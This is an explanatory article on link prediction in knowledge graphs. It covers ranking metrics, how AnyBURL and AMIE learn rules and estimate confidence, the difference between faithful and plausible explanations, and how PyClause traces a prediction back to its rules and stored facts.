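# Rules and attention weights as explanations of predicted links in knowledge graphs

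## Knowledge graphs, missing links and what an explanation should do

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each of which joins two entities by a relation. For example, worksFor(anna, google) means that Anna works for Google, with anna as the subject, worksFor as the relation and google as the object. An entity can be a person, a company, a city or something abstract, such as a profession. The triples can be drawn as a graph, with entities as points and triples as labelled arrows between them. Freebase, Wikidata and DBpedia are large public graphs of general knowledge, while Hetionet is a biomedical graph that connects genes, compounds and diseases.

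Almost every knowledge graph has gaps. FB15k-237, a standard test set taken from Freebase, has 14,505 entities and 237 relations. These could form about 50 billion different triples, of which the dataset contains 310,116. Most of the others are nonsense, like speaks(obama, europe), but some are true, and there are too many to check by hand. Link prediction, or knowledge graph completion, is the task of automatically finding the missing true triples from patterns in the existing ones.

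A missing triple is ambiguous. Under the closed-world assumption it is false, so if the graph lacks the triple (Anna, speaks, English), Anna does not speak English. Under the open-world assumption its truth is unknown. *Symbolic Rule-Based Knowledge Graph Completion* (Betz, 2025) also describes a compromise, the partial completeness assumption. If the graph contains one language for Lisa, it is assumed to contain all of her languages, while a person with no recorded language might speak any. Link prediction needs the open-world assumption, because under the closed-world assumption no true triples would be missing. But training a model usually requires false examples, and a graph contains none, so developers alter true triples and treat the results as false.

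### Ranking the candidates

Researchers test a link predictor by hiding some known triples and checking how well the model recovers them. Each hidden triple yields two queries. From speaks(bernd, english) come the tail query speaks(bernd, ?), with english as the hidden answer, and the head query speaks(?, english), with bernd as the hidden answer. The model scores candidate entities for each query, and sorting by score produces a ranking. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, in *Rule-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, a tutorial, work through this pair of rankings:

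| Position | speaks(bernd, ?) | speaks(?, english) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | german | anna |
| 2 | french | lisa |
| 3 | italian | bernd |
| 4 | english | |

Before reading off the ranks, the evaluator removes every other answer already known to be true from the data, so that the model isn't penalized for ranking true answers highly. Here speaks(bernd, german) and speaks(lisa, english) are known facts. Removing german and lisa leaves english at rank 3 and bernd at rank 2.

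Two measures summarise such ranks. The mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of 1/rank over all queries. Hits@k is the share of queries for which the right answer stands among the first k. For the two queries above:

- MRR = (1/3 + 1/2) / 2 ≈ 0.42
- Hits@1 = 0/2 = 0
- Hits@2 = 1/2 = 0.5

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The MRR is far more sensitive to changes near the top of the list than to changes further down. Moving from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.5 to a query's contribution, while moving from 100 to 99 adds about 0.0001. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can mislead. Two answers both start at rank 2, for an MRR of 0.5. If both drop to rank 3, the MRR falls to 0.33. If one stays at rank 2 and the other drops to rank 4, the loss is also two places in total, but the MRR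 falls only to 0.38.

These measures also conflict with the open-world assumption. In the head query above, anna outranks bernd, which counts as an error. But Anna may well speak English; the graph just has no triple for it. Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, object that standard ranking measures and the usual training with made-up negatives both treat "not in the graph" as "false". A good MRR therefore shows that a model recovers hidden facts, but not that the other candidates near the top are wrong, and link prediction is meant to find new facts among those candidates.

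### Two ways of scoring a missing triple

Suppose a graph contains these five triples, an elaboration of a case that Betz and colleagues use in their tutorial:

- internAt(anna, google)
- studentAt(anna, uni)
- locatedIn(uni, city)
- locatedIn(google, city)
- cooperatesWith(uni, google)

The graph has no triple about Anna's employer, and a model predicts worksFor(anna, google). Three paths lead from anna to google: one through her internship, one through the city that her university and Google share, and one through the cooperation between the university and Google.

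A rule-based model uses such routes explicitly. It might have the rule worksFor(X, Y) ← internAt(X, Y), which means that if X is an intern at Y, then X works for Y. The part to the right of the arrow is the body, and the part to the left is the head (which is unrelated to a head query). With anna for X and google for Y, the body becomes internAt(anna, google). The graph contains that triple, so the rule predicts worksFor(anna, google). Many interns never get the job, so the rule has a confidence, which is the share of its distinct predictions that are already facts in the graph. Other rules can predict the same triple through the university, and the model has to combine their confidences into one score. The model ranks only entities that at least one rule predicts, so every candidate comes with a rule and the stored triples that made it apply.

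During training, an embedding model assigns each entity and relation a vector, and an optimiser adjusts the vectors until true triples tend to score higher than made-up ones. Betz illustrates the scoring step with DistMult, a simple embedding model, using invented vectors of three numbers each. Google is (1.3, 0.2, −0.9), Anna is (1.5, −0.7, 0.1), and employerOf, the inverse of worksFor, is (0.9, −0.2, 0.4). DistMult multiplies the three vectors position by position and adds the products, which gives 1.76 + 0.03 − 0.04 = 1.75. This score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other candidates, and is not a probability. The model can compute a score for every entity in the graph, even absurd ones. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, DistMult gives the claim that Anna employs Google the same score as the claim that Google employs Anna.

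Newer designs sit between these two. A graph neural network builds an entity's vector by combining messages from its neighbours, so the stored triples around Anna enter the computation directly. According to the survey *Knowledge Graphs Meet Graph Neural Networks* (2026), models that pair such a network with a scoring function have become the mainstream approach. Some of these models give each neighbour an attention weight, a number that scales how much its message contributes, and developers often present these weights as explanations. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes a graph network as a learner of soft, weighted rules, which gives up the transparency of an explicit rule for wider coverage.

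### Three questions about one prediction

Someone who asks why a model proposed worksFor(anna, google) may want to know what the model computed, why the triple might be true, or what would change the prediction. People call answers to all three questions "explanations", but a good answer to one can be a bad answer to another.

The question of what the model computed is about the program. For the rule-based model, the answer is the rules that applied, the triples that made them apply, and the arithmetic on the rules' confidences. For DistMult, it is the sum of the three products above. That sum is a complete and exact record, but a human reader learns nothing from it because no single position in the vectors has a meaning that anyone can name. An explanation therefore has to use terms that a reader can understand, as well as being accurate about the computation.

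Why the triple might be true is a question about the world, and in one case from Betz the answer seems to differ from what the model computed. The query contains(?, Darwin) asks what contains the city of Darwin, and the hidden answer is Australia. The training triples state that Australia contains the Northern Territory and that the Northern Territory contains Darwin, which is a sensible reason to answer Australia. A rule-based model ranks Australia first. ComplEx, an extension of DistMult that uses complex numbers, ranks six Australian states above it, with South Australia at the top. Betz suspects that the states score well because they resemble the Northern Territory, which the graph already links to Darwin. RESCAL, an older embedding model, ranks Australia second, behind New South Wales. The chain through the Northern Territory is an excellent reason to believe the triple, but it is quite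 possibly a false explanation of why RESCAL ranked Australia second.

The reverse mistake is to treat a fact about the model as a fact about the world. Lonardi and colleagues consider a graph of medicines in which adding an interaction between drugs A and B raises the model's score for the triple "A treats disease C". The higher score is a fact about the model, and laboratory experiments are needed to find out whether the interaction improves treatment.

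Most explanation methods for embedding models identify stored triples that one could delete, or add, to change the model's prediction. These methods are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation after the model has made its prediction. Lonardi and colleagues distinguish necessary from sufficient explanations. A necessary explanation is the smallest set of training triples whose removal, followed by retraining, worsens the prediction's rank the most. A sufficient explanation is the smallest set that, as the only training data, would keep the rank as close as possible to the original. This definition of sufficiency is hard to apply to embedding models because a handful of triples is too little to learn useful vectors from, so researchers use substitutes.

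Betz tried deletion on the query employer(fisher, ?), about the physicist Michael Fisher, with King's College as the hidden answer. According to the training data, Fisher studied at King's College and worked for Leiden University. Over six training runs, ComplEx ranked King's College at 1.5 on average. The average rank was 2.8 without the triple about his studies, 31 without the Leiden triple, and 68 without either. The ranks varied a lot from run to run, but removing the Leiden triple worsened the average much more than removing the one about his studies. This is surprising because most people would call having studied at a college the better reason to think that someone worked there.

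The rule-based model behaved differently on the same query. It ranked King's College tenth, and two rules with nearly equal confidence supported the answer, one through each triple. Deleting either triple alone would not change the rank, because the other rule would still support the answer, but deleting both would push King's College out of the first fifty. Similarly, if internAt(anna, google) is deleted, the routes through Anna's university still lead to google. The internship can therefore be the main reason in the computation even if the prediction does not depend on that triple.

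### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on models of language, separate two qualities that many papers had run together. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. As *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes explicit, an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right. (Work on embeddings also uses "faithful" for something else. There, as Mashkova and Hoehndorf note, an embedding is faithful if it reproduces the logical consequences of the facts it was trained on, which has no bearing on explanations.)

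The explanation displayed for a prediction can be unrelated to how the model made it. In an invented example, a model answers every query about a person's employer by ranking companies by how many worksFor triples have them as the object. The entity google, with 900, always comes first, regardless of the person in the query. A second program then looks for a short link between that person and the top answer and displays it as the explanation. For Anna, it displays internAt(anna, google), although the model didn't use that triple.

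Most readers would accept that explanation, so it is highly plausible. But it is entirely unfaithful, because google still has 900 triples and still comes first when the internship is deleted. A faithful explanation would be that google has more recorded employees than any other company in the graph. That is a poor reason to believe anything about Anna in particular, and a user deciding whether to rely on the model would be much better off knowing that the model uses it.

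*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of language models, proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps people guess the model's answers to similar questions. In this case, someone who believed the internship story would wrongly expect a different answer for Bernd, who was never an intern at Google, whereas knowing about the counting would let them predict the answer correctly for Bernd and everyone else.

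Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot replace such a test. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot assess faithfulness, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Nor do better decisions by users show that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and their performance improves, although they learn nothing from the highlights about how the system reached its answers. In their example of a judge who consults a model's forecast of reoffending, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome.

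They also think that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" need checking, including claims based on attention. A rule-based model has a stronger claim because its rules produce the score, but showing only one of the hundreds of rules that can support a prediction may still misrepresent the computation. Researchers cannot directly observe how most neural models reach their decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that they therefore rely on substitute measures, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

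Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against judging an explanation as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation simplifies, so it will fail somewhere, and they would rather ask how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs. In the Fisher case, an explanation of ComplEx's ranking that mentioned only the Leiden triple would count as partly faithful, because deleting that triple caused much of the worsening of the ranking on average, and deleting the other triple as well worsened it further.

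## How rules are learned and given a confidence

A rule-based model gets its rules and their confidences from a program that learns them from the graph beforehand. One such program is AnyBURL, short for Anytime Bottom-Up Rule Learning, which Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Anytime Bottom-Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*. "Bottom-up" means that it starts from individual facts and generalises them. "Anytime" means that a user can stop it at any moment and keep the rules found so far. AnyBURL repeats five steps:

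1. Sample a path from the graph.
2. Turn the path into a rule without variables.
3. Generalise that rule by replacing entities with variables.
4. Estimate the confidence of each resulting rule.
5. Keep the rules that pass the thresholds for quality.

### From a path to a rule

Suppose the graph contains speaks(ed, dutch). Starting from ed, AnyBURL walks at random along stored triples, in either direction, and gives each available triple the same chance. One walk leads from ed to the Netherlands, where he lives, and on to Dutch, the language of that country. The original triple becomes the head of a rule and the walk becomes its body:

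- speaks(ed, dutch) ← lives(ed, netherlands), lang(netherlands, dutch)

This rule can derive only a triple that the graph already contains. Replacing entities with variables gives three more useful ones:

- speaks(X, Y) ← lives(X, A), lang(A, Y)
- speaks(X, dutch) ← lives(X, A), lang(A, dutch)
- speaks(ed, Y) ← lives(ed, A), lang(A, Y)

This walk ends at dutch, so it forms a cycle with the head triple. Random walks seldom form cycles, so for the last step AnyBURL checks whether a stored triple completes one. Walks that end elsewhere also give rules. For example, a walk from ed to his spouse Lisa and then to her birthplace, Amsterdam, gives speaks(X, dutch) ← married(X, A), born(A, amsterdam). It also gives the much looser rule that anyone whose spouse was born somewhere speaks Dutch.

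Some generalisations are useless. For instance, gender(X, Y) ← lives(X, usa) implies only that everyone who lives in the US has some gender, which doesn't help rank the answers to gender(john, ?). AnyBURL avoids these by writing down the useful patterns directly.

The program also has to divide its time between kinds of path. The 2019 version moved on to longer paths once more than 99% of the rules found in a one-second span were already known. As Betz and colleagues explain, the current version treats each kind of path like a slot machine whose payout depends on its rules' confidence, length and number of correct predictions. By default, each kind of path gets computing time in proportion to its latest payout. The default settings also limit cyclic paths to three body triples and other paths to one, so AnyBURL would find the rule about Ed's spouse only with different settings.

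### Four types of rule

AnyBURL learns four main types of rule. A binary rule has two variables in its head, while a unary rule has one variable and one constant (a fixed entity).

| Type | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | speaks(X, Y) ← lives(X, A), lang(A, Y) | People speak the language of the country they live in |
| Unary with a constant in the body | speaks(X, german) ← lives(X, germany) | People who live in Germany speak German |
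| Unary with a dangling variable | profession(X, actor) ← actedIn(X, A) | Anyone who acted in any film is an actor |
| Unary with an empty body | speaks(X, english) ← | People speak English |

The rule about Germany can be useful alongside the general rule above it because the graph might lack the triple that gives Germany's language. The two rules can also differ in confidence. In an invented example from Betz and colleagues, the general rule has a confidence of 0.8 and the German one 0.95, so the specific rule gives a better-founded score for a prediction about a resident of Germany.

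Taken literally, the rule with the empty body would imply that everything speaks English, including cities. AnyBURL therefore applies it only to queries such as speaks(anna, ?), which presuppose that Anna speaks something. The rule's confidence is the share of English among the answers to such queries. It relies only on how common an answer is, much like the invented model that always named google as the employer. But because it is written as a rule, a reader can see that the prediction used nothing about Anna.

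### AMIE's exhaustive search

AMIE, which Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues presented in *AMIE* (2013), works in the opposite direction. It starts from the most general rule for a relation, one with an empty body, and makes it more specific. *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (Eiter, Soldà and Xia, 2026) describes three ways AMIE extends a body. It can add a triple pattern that introduces a new variable, introduces a fixed entity, or links two variables already in the rule. AMIE queues each extended rule for further extension unless its head coverage, the share of the head relation's stored triples that the rule predicts, is below a threshold, originally 1%. Adding conditions can never raise head coverage, so AMIE can safely abandon a rule below the threshold together with all its extensions.

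AMIE outputs only closed rules, in which every variable appears at least twice, so it never produces the rule about actors. But its rule bodies need not form a path. Unlike AnyBURL, it could learn worksFor(X, Y) ← internAt(X, Y), livesIn(X, A), bornIn(X, A), a rule about interns who still live in the city where they were born.

AMIE finds every rule that qualifies under its settings, but it may not finish in an acceptable time on very large graphs. AnyBURL finds the common patterns early but isn't guaranteed to find the rest. Meilicke and colleagues tested it on YAGO3-10, a graph of about a million triples on people, places and organisations. They measured how long it took to reach the 99% mark, at which nearly all newly sampled rules are repeats. Cyclic rules with three body triples reached it after 84 seconds, while unary rules with one body triple had not reached it after 30,000 seconds.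 Rules can still be missing at the 99% mark, because common patterns are sampled repeatedly. If AnyBURL has no rule for a pattern, the pattern may have failed the thresholds or never been sampled.

### Support and confidence

Consider the rule worksFor(X, Y) ← internAt(X, Y) and a small invented graph:

| Person | Recorded internship | Recorded employer |
|---|---|---|
| anna | google | none |
| bernd | siemens | siemens |
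| carla | google | google |
| david | sap | bosch |
| emma | bosch | bosch |
| farid | siemens | none |
| gina | none | google |

The rule makes six predictions, one for each intern. Three of them are already in the graph, those for bernd, carla and emma. The number of predictions that are stored facts is the rule's support, and dividing it by the number of all predictions gives the confidence:

- support = 3
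- confidence = 3/6 = 0.5
- head coverage = 3/5 = 0.6, because the graph has five worksFor triples

Only distinct predictions count. If Anna had studied at two universities that cooperate with Google, the rule worksFor(X, Y) ← studentAt(X, A), cooperatesWith(A, Y) would still make only one prediction about her and Google. Galárraga and colleagues show that a measure that counted groundings would go up if the irrelevant condition hasFriend(X, Z) were added to a rule, because each person's groundings would be multiplied by their number of friends.

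Confidence is also misleading if two variables can stand for the same entity. For example, the rule speaks(X, Y) ← lives(X, A), lives(B, A), speaks(B, Y) predicts that people speak the languages of others who live in the same place. Suppose a town's only residents are Lisa, who speaks English, and Tom, who speaks French, and the graph lists no other languages for them. If B can be the same person as X, the rule makes two correct predictions, that Lisa speaks English and Tom speaks French, and two wrong ones, that Lisa speaks French and Tom speaks English. Its confidence is 2/4 = 0.5. But each correct prediction is derived from the triple it predicts, so predictions of this kind can never produce a new triple. If B must be a different person from X, only the two wrong predictions remain and the confidence is 0. AnyBURL therefore requires different variables to stand for different entities,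 a convention called object identity.

### Estimating confidence from a sample

Computing an exact confidence can require listing a very large number of groundings. Each extra triple in the body adds another join, and under object identity the program must also track which entities it has already used. AnyBURL therefore estimates confidence from a sample.

The first version picked a random starting entity and collected groundings by depth-first search, following one branch to its end before trying the next. This goes wrong at hubs, entities with very many triples, such as usa or female. If the search enters usa early, groundings that pass through usa can fill the whole sample. A rule about countries in general then gets the confidence of a narrower rule about the US.

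The current version lists each possible starting entity once, picks from the list at random and follows one random route through the rule body each time. By default it stops after 1,000 different predictions, 100,000 attempts or five repeats in a row. A hub can no longer dominate the sample as easily. But because each starting entity is equally likely to be picked, those with many predictions have less weight in the sample than in the exact confidence.

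*MPRM* (2025), which presents a competing rule miner, criticizes sampling for giving up accuracy to save computation, and instead uses a measure based on a Markov chain, a model of step-by-step random movement. The loss of accuracy seems to have little effect on ranking. AnyBURL's developers replaced sampled confidences with exact ones on two graphs where this was feasible, and the quality of the rankings hardly changed. With binary rules alone, exact values were better by about half a percentage point on one of the graphs. However, an individual confidence shown to a user could still be noticeably off.

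### Is a confidence a probability?

Betz and colleagues interpret a rule's confidence as the likelihood that one of its predictions is true. *On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Betz, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) instead treats it as an approximation of the probability that the rule itself is true, in which case all its predictions are true. This is convenient for combining several rules, but hard to take literally, because a rule with even one exception, like the internship rule, is false as a general law. A user who sees "0.5" next to a prediction will more naturally take it as the chance that the prediction is right, but there are several reasons to doubt that it is.

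Standard confidence counts predicted facts that are absent from the graph as errors. In the table above, the predictions for anna and farid lower the confidence, although both may well be true. According to Galárraga and colleagues, standard confidence does not distinguish between "false" and "unknown". As an estimate of how often a rule's new predictions are true, it can be too high or too low, depending on how complete the graph is, which is usually unknown. Suppose a rule makes 100 predictions, 80 of them true, and the graph contains 60 of the true ones. The confidence is 0.6, which is below the rule's real success rate of 0.8. But link prediction uses only the 40 predictions that the graph lacks, and 20 of those are true, so the success rate on new triples is 0.5, lower than the confidence. If the graph contained only 20 of the 80 true triples, the confidence would be 0.2, far below the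 success rate on new triples of 60/80 = 0.75.

AMIE addresses this with the partial completeness assumption (PCA), under which a person with one recorded employer has no others. Its PCA confidence divides the support by the number of predictions whose subject has at least one recorded object for the head relation. In the table, this excludes anna and farid, who have no recorded employer, but still counts david as an error, so the PCA confidence is 3/4 = 0.75. *ChatRule* (2023), a paper on learning rules with language models, calls cases like david's hard negatives and cases like anna's soft negatives.

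PCA confidence works best for relations with one object per subject, such as place of birth. If the graph records only one of a bilingual person's languages, a correct prediction of the other counts as an error. *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (2024), a survey, points out that PCA confidence also assumes a direction of prediction, usually the one with fewer answers. It suits predicting a person's languages better than predicting all the speakers of a language, but link prediction tests include both. PCA confidence can also be too high for a rule such as diedIn(X, Y) ← livesIn(X, Y), because it leaves out people with no recorded place of death. These people are mostly still alive, so nearly all the rule's new predictions about them are false.

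Another problem is that rare rules have unreliable confidences. A rule with 3 correct predictions out of 4 has the same confidence as one with 750 out of 1,000, though the first result could easily be luck. AnyBURL has many rules of the first sort, especially rules with constants. Meilicke and colleagues therefore add 5 to the number of predictions before dividing, a form of smoothing:

- 3 / (4 + 5) ≈ 0.33
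- 750 / (1,000 + 5) ≈ 0.75

The frequent rule's confidence barely changes, while the rare rule's falls sharply. This ranks the rules more sensibly, but 0.33 is no longer a success rate. The 2019 version also discarded rules with fewer than two correct predictions, a lax threshold because the triple from which AnyBURL derived a rule already counts as one.

That triple is also part of a wider problem. AnyBURL finds its rules and scores them on the same graph, and among millions of candidates, some will score well by chance. Suppose 100,000 rules make four predictions each, and each prediction has an independent 30% chance of being correct. About 8,400 of the rules will get at least three right and have an unsmoothed confidence of 0.75 or more. There are some signs of this in practice. On two older benchmarks, Meilicke and colleagues found slightly worse results after 10,000 seconds of learning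 than after shorter runs, and they suspect that very specific rules had added noise. The effect was small, and doubling the time again changed almost nothing on either benchmark.

Measuring calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match actual success rates, could settle the matter. If a perfectly calibrated model scores 100 predictions at 0.99, 99 should be correct on average. *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* (2020) shows that this is difficult to measure because calibration methods, like training, need false examples, which the benchmarks lack. That study, which is about embedding models, treats the hidden answer as the only correct one. It tests predictions of the relation between two given entities, because such queries usually have fewer correct answers. The same problem applies to rules. To find out whether rules with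 a confidence of 0.6 are right 60% of the time on new triples, someone would have to check a sample of those triples against another source. Until then, a confidence of 0.6 is best read as a proportion calculated from the stored graph, which is useful for ordering candidates.

### Which rules to keep

Even for ordering candidates, a rule with high confidence is not necessarily useful. In October 2026 Eiter and colleagues tested whether it is better to run AnyBURL for an hour and then delete most of the rules, or to stop it early, when it has learned as many rules as would be kept. They chose which rules to keep by support, confidence, PCA confidence, or a "balanced" version of support that reserves places for each relation according to how often it occurs in a validation set. The table shows the MRR, counting only the top 100 candidates, when they kept 1% of the rules. WN18RR is a graph of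 English words, and CoDEx-M covers general knowledge.

| Graph | All rules | Support | Balanced | Confidence | PCA confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 0.496 | 0.483 | 0.480 | 0.356 | 0.058 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.332 | 0.295 | 0.304 | 0.106 | 0.092 |
| CoDEx-M | 0.320 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.154 | 0.194 |
| YAGO3-10 | 0.566 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.457 | 0.407 |

Selecting rules by support loses little performance, while selecting them by either kind of confidence does much worse. Eiter and colleagues attribute the poor result for PCA confidence to rules that are right when they apply but hardly ever apply. On FB15k-237, the 1% of rules with the highest PCA confidence could produce the correct answer, at any rank, for only 15% of the test queries, compared with 89% for the 1% with the highest support. When the high-confidence rules did produce the correct answer, they ranked it higher, with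 an MRR of 0.61 against 0.33, though those queries may be easier. When 10% of the rules were kept, both kinds of confidence slightly outperformed support on YAGO3-10, but not on the other three graphs.

Pruning rules after learning also worked better than stopping early when the target number of rules was very small. With about 0.1% of the rules for YAGO3-10 (2,742 rules), the MRR was 0.46 after pruning by support and 0.06 after early stopping. At about 0.5%, the two methods were practically equal on YAGO3-10, but pruning was still clearly better on FB15k-237. Early stopping did much better at 0.1% on Nations, a small graph of international relations, but Eiter and colleagues treat that result as exploratory because there were only 201 test triples.

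Pruning also affects whether a person can inspect the whole model. For WN18RR, which has only 11 relations, AnyBURL learned about 70,000 rules in an hour, and the 64 with the highest support, few enough for anyone to read, still reached an MRR of 0.42. For FB15k-237, which has far more relations, it learned about six million rules, and the 5,338 with the highest support reached an MRR of only 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the full set.

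## How a single prediction is traced to its rules and facts

A rule-based model can have millions of rules, but only a small share of them bear on any one triple. To trace a prediction, a program searches for the rules that produce it and for the stored triples that make those rules apply. Betz and colleagues use three rules about employment as an example, with these confidences:

- 0.64: worksFor(X, Y) ← internAt(X, Y)
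- 0.44: worksFor(X, Y) ← studentAt(X, A), locatedIn(A, B), locatedIn(Y, B)
- 0.41: worksFor(X, Y) ← studentAt(X, A), cooperatesWith(A, Y)

For the triple worksFor(anna, google), the program goes through four steps:

1. Select the rules whose head fits the triple. The head must have the relation worksFor, and if it names an entity, that entity must be in the triple too.
2. Replace X with anna and Y with google throughout each rule.
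3. Search for entities to put in place of the remaining variables so that the graph contains every triple in the body.
4. Return each rule for which the search succeeds, with all the groundings it found.

Given the five triples about Anna, her university and Google, all three rules succeed:

| Rule | Confidence | Remaining variables | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internship | 0.64 | none | internAt(anna, google) |
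| Shared city | 0.44 | A = uni, B = city | studentAt(anna, uni), locatedIn(uni, city), locatedIn(google, city) |
| Cooperation | 0.41 | A = uni | studentAt(anna, uni), cooperatesWith(uni, google) |

If Lisa studied at the same university but never interned at Google, only the shared-city and cooperation rules predict worksFor(lisa, google). Comparing her trace with Anna's therefore shows that any difference in their scores comes from the internship.

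For a query such as worksFor(anna, ?), the program replaces only X, and each grounding it finds gives a candidate for Y. Without object identity, the shared-city rule would predict that Anna works for her own university, because the university is in the same city as itself.

The program applies each rule once, directly to the stored triples, and doesn't feed the results into other rules. Betz gives an example in which Anna lives in London. Under one rule, people who live in London live in the UK, and under another, people who live in the UK speak English. Chaining the rules would yield speaks(anna, english), but the model doesn't predict this because neither rule yields it alone. The restriction loses some predictions but keeps explanations short, since each is one rule deep and cites only triples from the graph.

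### Isoetarine and asthma

*PyClause* (Betz, Galárraga and colleagues, 2024) presents a Python library of the same name that traces predictions using rules from AnyBURL, AMIE or any other source. The library does not chain rules because doing so can take too long. ProbLog, which does chain them, had not finished after two hours on WN18RR, even with only 400 rules and 20 queries.

Their main example uses Hetionet, the biomedical graph. It has more than two million triples, of which only about 700 state that a compound treats a disease. A user looking for new uses of the drug isoetarine enters the query treats(isoetarine, ?). The top answer is asthma, with a score of 0.449. One of the rules behind it is treats(X, asthma) ← binds(X, ADRB2). ADRB2 is a gene, and the protein it encodes is a receptor found in the airways, among other places, which can cause them to relax. Another rule is treats(X,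 Y) ← resembles(A, X), treats(A, Y), which means that a drug may treat whatever a similar drug treats. When the user asks why this rule predicted asthma, PyClause returns three groundings, the first of which is:

```
['Salbutamol', 'resembles', 'Isoetarine']
['Salbutamol', 'treats', 'asthma']
```

So one reason for the prediction is that isoetarine resembles salbutamol, which the graph already lists as a treatment for asthma.

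More drugs may resemble isoetarine and treat asthma, as salbutamol does, than the three groundings show. In the tutorial version of the example, the user checks whether resemblance is symmetric in Hetionet with the rule resembles(X, Y) ← resembles(Y, X). None of this rule's 6,486 predictions are in the graph, so Hetionet records each resemblance in only one direction. The rule behind the salbutamol grounding matches only resemblances that list the other drug before isoetarine, so it would miss an asthma drug A recorded as resembles(isoetarine, A).

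PyClause can add a rule's predictions to the graph, which would fix this gap. But the added triples would then look just like the original facts in later explanations, which is riskier when the rule is often wrong.

According to PyClause's *Triple Explanations*, the full output is three lists: the triples to explain, the rules that predict each one, and the groundings of each rule. The lists leave out the rules' confidences, which a user has to look up separately. The explanation tool on the AnyBURL website puts everything on one line. For a predicted link between two verbs in WN18RR, it prints the predicted triple, the same triple in reverse, the numbers 572, 533 and 0.93, and a rule that the relation is symmetric. The rule made 572 predictions, 533 of which were in the graph, so its confidence is 0.93.

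### What kind of reason a rule gives

A full explanation of this sort combines a general pattern, a measure of how often it has held, and the facts that make it apply. For isoetarine, the pattern is that similar drugs treat the same diseases, the measure is the rule's confidence, and the facts are the two triples about salbutamol. The resulting argument is that drugs similar to those that treat a disease have often treated it too, and isoetarine is such a drug. A pharmacologist could dispute any part of this, for example by denying that the two drugs are alike or by arguing that small chemical differences often matter for asthma.

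A rule's track record is easy to leave out of an explanation, but the explanation can be very misleading without it. A toy example in the PyClause documentation predicts that Marta is a citizen of Italy, because she was born in Rome and Rome is Italy's capital, and that Bernd is a citizen of Australia, because he teaches English and English is a language of England. The software returns both explanations in the same form. Only the rules' track records show how much weaker the case for Bernd is. Marta's rule was correct in 350 of 1,000 predictions, and Bernd's in 5 of 100.

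In *Rule Learning from Knowledge Graphs Guided by Embedding Models*, Ho, Stepanova and colleagues warn that a rule's track record can mislead if the graph is far from complete. This warning is relevant to Hetionet, which has only about 700 treatments.

Betz describes the search for such explanations as abduction, which means reasoning back from an observation to facts that would account for it. In this definition, an explanation is a minimal set of facts from which the triple follows, given the rules. The best explanation uses the rule with the highest confidence. The facts account for the triple only in the sense that they and the rule logically imply it, whether or not they helped make it true.

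### Exact for the model, but not always a cause

The trace is exact because the model makes the prediction with the same search that finds the rules and groundings, so no separate program has to estimate afterwards how the prediction was made. Anyone with the graph and the rules can repeat the search and get the same result.

Betz calls such predictions "fully explainable" and adds that a user who disagrees with a rule can delete it to prevent the prediction. That works only if no other rule makes the same prediction, and two other rules also predict Anna's link. Deleting the internship rule would also affect predictions about everyone else who has been an intern. A trace explains a candidate's score but not its rank. To learn why asthma came first for isoetarine, the user would also need to check the rules for the diseases ranked below it.

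Even a perfect trace may give a reason that has little to do with why the triple is true. PyClause's *Rules for Knowledge Graphs* includes the rule about Marta with a real confidence from YAGO, 0.787:

- isCitizenOf(X, Y) ← wasBornIn(X, A), hasCapital(Y, A)

Being born in Rome is good evidence of Italian citizenship, but Rome's status as the capital is irrelevant, since someone born in Milan is about as likely to be Italian. A model might still predict that Marta, who was born in Rome, is Italian by using the rule that people born in a country's capital are citizens of that country. The rule accurately explains the model's prediction. But if Italy moved its capital to Milan and the graph was updated, the rule would stop predicting that Marta is Italian, though her citizenship would not have changed.

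Confidence measures only how often the head is in the graph when the body is, so it doesn't show whether the body caused the head, the head caused the body, or something else caused both. One of Betz and colleagues' example rules predicts that a person is female if she is married to a man. Her marriage is sensible evidence that she is female, but not the cause. In Betz's example of the voice actress Miyuki Sawashiro, a rule with a confidence of 0.76 predicts that she is Japanese because she was born in Tokyo, which is in Japan. Other rules can predict the same thing from her living in Tokyo, which could easily be a result of her being Japanese. Betz acknowledges that some learned rules may describe spurious regularities.

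The ADRB2 rule requires only that a drug binds to the receptor, though it looks more like a causal explanation because relaxing the airways is a way to treat asthma. Beta blockers such as propranolol also bind to the receptor, but they block it and can trigger asthma attacks. If the graph records that binding, the rule predicts that propranolol treats asthma, with the same confidence and an equally clear grounding. A reliable correlation may be enough for an editor deciding which missing triples to check first, but someone choosing a drug to test on patients also needs to know how it acts on the receptor.

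### When the trace explains little

Rules with an empty body, such as speaks(X, english) ←, give almost no reason for a prediction because they have no facts to show. In an invented example from Betz and colleagues, this rule has a confidence of 0.623. PyClause's *Rule Types and Syntax* explains that such rules cannot score an individual triple. As a result, english might appear in the ranking for speaks(anna, ?) because of this rule alone, but a user who then asked about speaks(anna, english) would get no rule and a score of zero.

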